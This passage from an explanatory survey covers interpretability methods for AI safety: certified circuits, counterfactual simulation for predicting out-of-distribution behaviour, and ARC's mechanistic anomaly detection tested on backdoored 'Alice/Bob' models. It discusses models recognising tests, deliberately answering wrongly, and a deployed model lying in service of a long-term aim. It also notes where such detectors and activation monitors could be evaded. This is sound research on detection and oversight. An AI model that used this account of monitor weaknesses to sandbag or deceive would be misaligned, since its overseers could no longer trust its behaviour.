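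*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate a similar limit. If researchers change some activations and a model starts refusing, they have learned that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that it will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules). Even if they know what a change would have done on one particular prompt, they need further assumptions about how the network works to predict what it would do on others.

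Testers can usually separate two features by varying one without the other. In the small network, the inputs 1, 0 would expose the mistake. Separating "harmful" from "looks like a test" is harder, because testers need harmful requests that the model doesn't recognise as tests, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Repeating a circuit search can return a different circuit even on familiar inputs, as happened with the Pythia models. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee against some of this instability. They randomly drop examples from a dataset, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. In their usual settings for images, each example has a 60% chance of being dropped. They include a component in the final circuit only if they can be confident that it would appear in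 more than 95% of such searches.

If someone adds one new example to the dataset, 60% of the searches drop it and are unaffected. A component that appeared in at least 95% of searches will therefore still appear in at least 55%, even if the new example removes it from the circuit in all the other 40%. With two new examples, only 36% of searches drop both, so the component's share could fall to 31%. These settings therefore guarantee that the component still appears in a majority of searches after one change to the dataset, but not after two.

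In general, if p is the chance of dropping an example and τ is the required share, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

A change can be an addition, a removal or a replacement. With larger datasets, the researchers could drop more examples each time and extend the guarantee to up to 59 changes.

Their theorem states that each decision to include or exclude a component stays the same, but this argument supports the slightly weaker claim that a component can't switch from "in" to "out". It can still switch from "in" to "undecided". Suppose a component appears in every circuit unless one odd picture is present, and adding that picture lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%. The component still has a majority but no longer meets the 95% requirement, so the procedure would leave it undecided.

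The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. For GPT-2 on the task with Ann and Bob, the certified circuit matched the ordinary one's accuracy with 58% fewer connections. The difference in accuracy was most striking on a set of difficult photographs, where the full image network identified 7% correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%.

That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers found a separate circuit for each kind of object and tested it only on pictures of that object. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. The whole network gets nearly all of these pictures wrong, so a circuit that gets 94% of them right can't be a faithful account of how the network handles them.

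The guarantee also applies to the list of examples used to find a circuit, not to the mechanism the network will use on a new input. Suppose we add one prompt from deployment to a thousand test prompts and the circuit stays the same. The network may still handle the new prompt in a completely different way, because one prompt among a thousand may have too little influence to change the circuit. The guarantee would also certify the wrong circuit if the search method made the same mistake every time. Stability still helps when researchers compare circuits from two kinds of input, because it removes one source of spurious differences.

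### Looking for a familiar variable in a new run

A more direct approach is to examine the new run itself. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a variable found on familiar inputs could help predict when the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model would answer unfamiliar ones correctly.

They began with algorithms that earlier research had proposed for each task, and used DAS to find where the model stored the main variable. In the task with Ann and Bob, that variable is again whether the giver was named first or second. Suppose the new sentence is "Chloé and Étienne found a mango, and Étienne gave it to", where the giver was named second. We copy the activations for that variable into a run on a familiar sentence, "Tom and Sue found a key, and Tom gave it to". The model would normally answer "Sue",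 but the answer would be "Tom" if the giver had been named second.

The researchers repeat this swap with many familiar sentences. If the answers usually change as predicted, the new run has probably computed the variable in the usual way, and its own answer is more likely to be right. They call this counterfactual simulation.

They compared it with two simpler methods. One uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer, as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the answer will be right. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are some of the scores on familiar inputs and then on changed ones:

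| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Ann and Bob (names from another language) | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam (added distraction) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

The probe for prices was excellent on familiar inputs but poor after the change, which suggests it had relied on something that only correlated with right answers. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

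This is good evidence that learning about a model's mechanism in one setting can help researchers in another. It also answers one objection to causal abstraction, that a match might describe the tested inputs but predict nothing about other inputs.

The method works best when researchers already know how the model does the task. On the exam, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and the advantage over confidence was small. On prices, the result in the table also depended on knowing how to read a yes or no from the model's reply. A version that only compared word-pieces scored 0.62, no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues also found that swaps worked very well for some variables in early layers that barely helped predict correctness, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

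The tested changes were harmless, such as new names or a different currency, but safety testers also worry about a model that answers wrongly on purpose. In its simplest form, the method copies a variable from the new run into a familiar run and checks whether the familiar run then gives the new run's answer. If the model computed the variable correctly and then overrode it, the two answers would differ and the new run would fail the check. But if the model altered the variable itself, the familiar run would give the same wrong answer and the new run would pass.

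### Detecting an unusual reason

For most of what language models do, nobody has an algorithm to test. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed for ARC, is meant to work without one. A computer would find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, which could take any form, and check whether it also explains what the model does on a new input. *Research agenda*, a proposal for studying abstractions of computations, points out that we can ask whether a computation uses the same mechanism as before without understanding that mechanism.

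ARC's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the camera.

Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's behaviour on input x, such as 1 if it predicts that the diamond will appear and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation accounts for how f varies around its average over a set of normal inputs, D. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference between f(x*) and that average the same explanation accounts for. This method looks for inputs that the model handles in a strange way, even if they look normal, whereas an ordinary search for anomalies looks for inputs that are themselves strange.

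An explanation may include several reasons, and a few bad ones may have slipped into the training data. In ARC's simplest case, the reasons never overlap, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the cases in which the diamond appears. The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, only that together they account for less than some small share, ε. A set of reasons S is then "plausibly good" if

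Σ pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ pₖ over all reasons.

For a new input, we look for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's behaviour. If it explains little or nothing, we treat the input as suspicious. Here is an example with ε set at 1%:

| Why the diamond appears | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | If a new input depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door was locked | 70% | No | Accepted |
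| A guard was present | 29.3% | No | Accepted |
| A dog scared the thief away | 0.4% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |

Without the dog and the tampering, the other reasons still cover 99.3% of the cases, so a plausibly good set can omit both. The method flags the tampering even though no one labelled it as bad, but it also wrongly flags the dog.

ARC stresses that the reasons must be real parts of the explanation, like the terms in a sum. If we could sort individual cases into reasons however we liked, the test would mean nothing, because we would have the same freedom that let us match Putnam's rock to any sequence.

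### Objections to the proposal

The most basic difficulty is that nobody had a satisfactory definition of an explanation when ARC made the proposal. ARC was working on a definition and thought causal scrubbing might provide another. ARC also acknowledged that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour might be impossible in practice.

The method may also flag behaviour that people want. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, then when the AI stops a thief, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the method may flag this clever defence along with the tampering. An early commenter on ARC's post thought the typical important case would be like this, with people wanting an AI to do something for an unusual reason.

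As a remedy, ARC suggests using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that one fact explains both the picture and the weight. A thief who takes it has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The method would therefore look for the common cause of the two readings, and accept a new defence if that cause is still the diamond being safe. But a thief's plan to fool both sensors is also a common cause, so the explanation would have to distinguish the plan from the diamond's safety.

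It is also unclear how broadly to describe a reason. The model that starts giving false answers once deployed may be serving the same long-term aim throughout. If its reason is described as "this serves my aim", the reason is the same in training and deployment. ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would separate the two cases. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in deployment they vary with its strategy. The more detailed description seems more useful to a safety tester, but the method needs some way to choose it, and if the description is too detailed, every new input will look like an anomaly.

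### Experiments with Alice and Bob

ARC recommended starting with models that have a backdoor, because the experimenters then know which runs use the unusual mechanism. This task is easier than searching a model for a hidden backdoor, since the detector is given the input that triggers the behaviour and only has to flag that input as abnormal. ARC also suggested natural cases. For example, a model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because it classifies the first as true, or because it classifies the second as true. A good method should distinguish these runs even though the answer is the same.

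EleutherAI's models answer accurately when the prompt contains "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it contains "Bob:". They are well suited to testing whether a detector can detect a change in reasoning. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the detector can't succeed just by looking for mistakes. The detector learns what activations look like on normal runs and then has to flag runs that differ.

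*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that used many kinds of internal features and many ways of scoring how unusual those features were. Some detectors separated the two kinds of run very well on some tasks, but none did so on all tasks. The paper concludes that such methods may already be useful where little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them where mistakes would be serious.

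Even a perfect score could be misleading, because every Bob prompt contains a name that the normal prompts lack, and a detector might react to the name instead of the change of method. Adding prompts that begin with "Carol:", a new name that doesn't trigger Bob's rule, would help check this. If the detector flags Carol prompts as often as Bob prompts, it is detecting unfamiliar input rather than a different mechanism.

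These detectors also skip the first step ARC proposed, which is to explain why the model behaves as it does. They only measure how unusual the activations are. A run can have unusual activations even when the model follows its usual method, for example when someone asks an ordinary question in an unusual style. Its activations can also be ordinary except for one small difference that changes the answer.

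Practical demand for such methods has grown. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour if written reasoning kept becoming less informative. It was investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. An activation monitor would constantly run into the problem with Carol, because real conversations differ from test prompts in many harmless ways.
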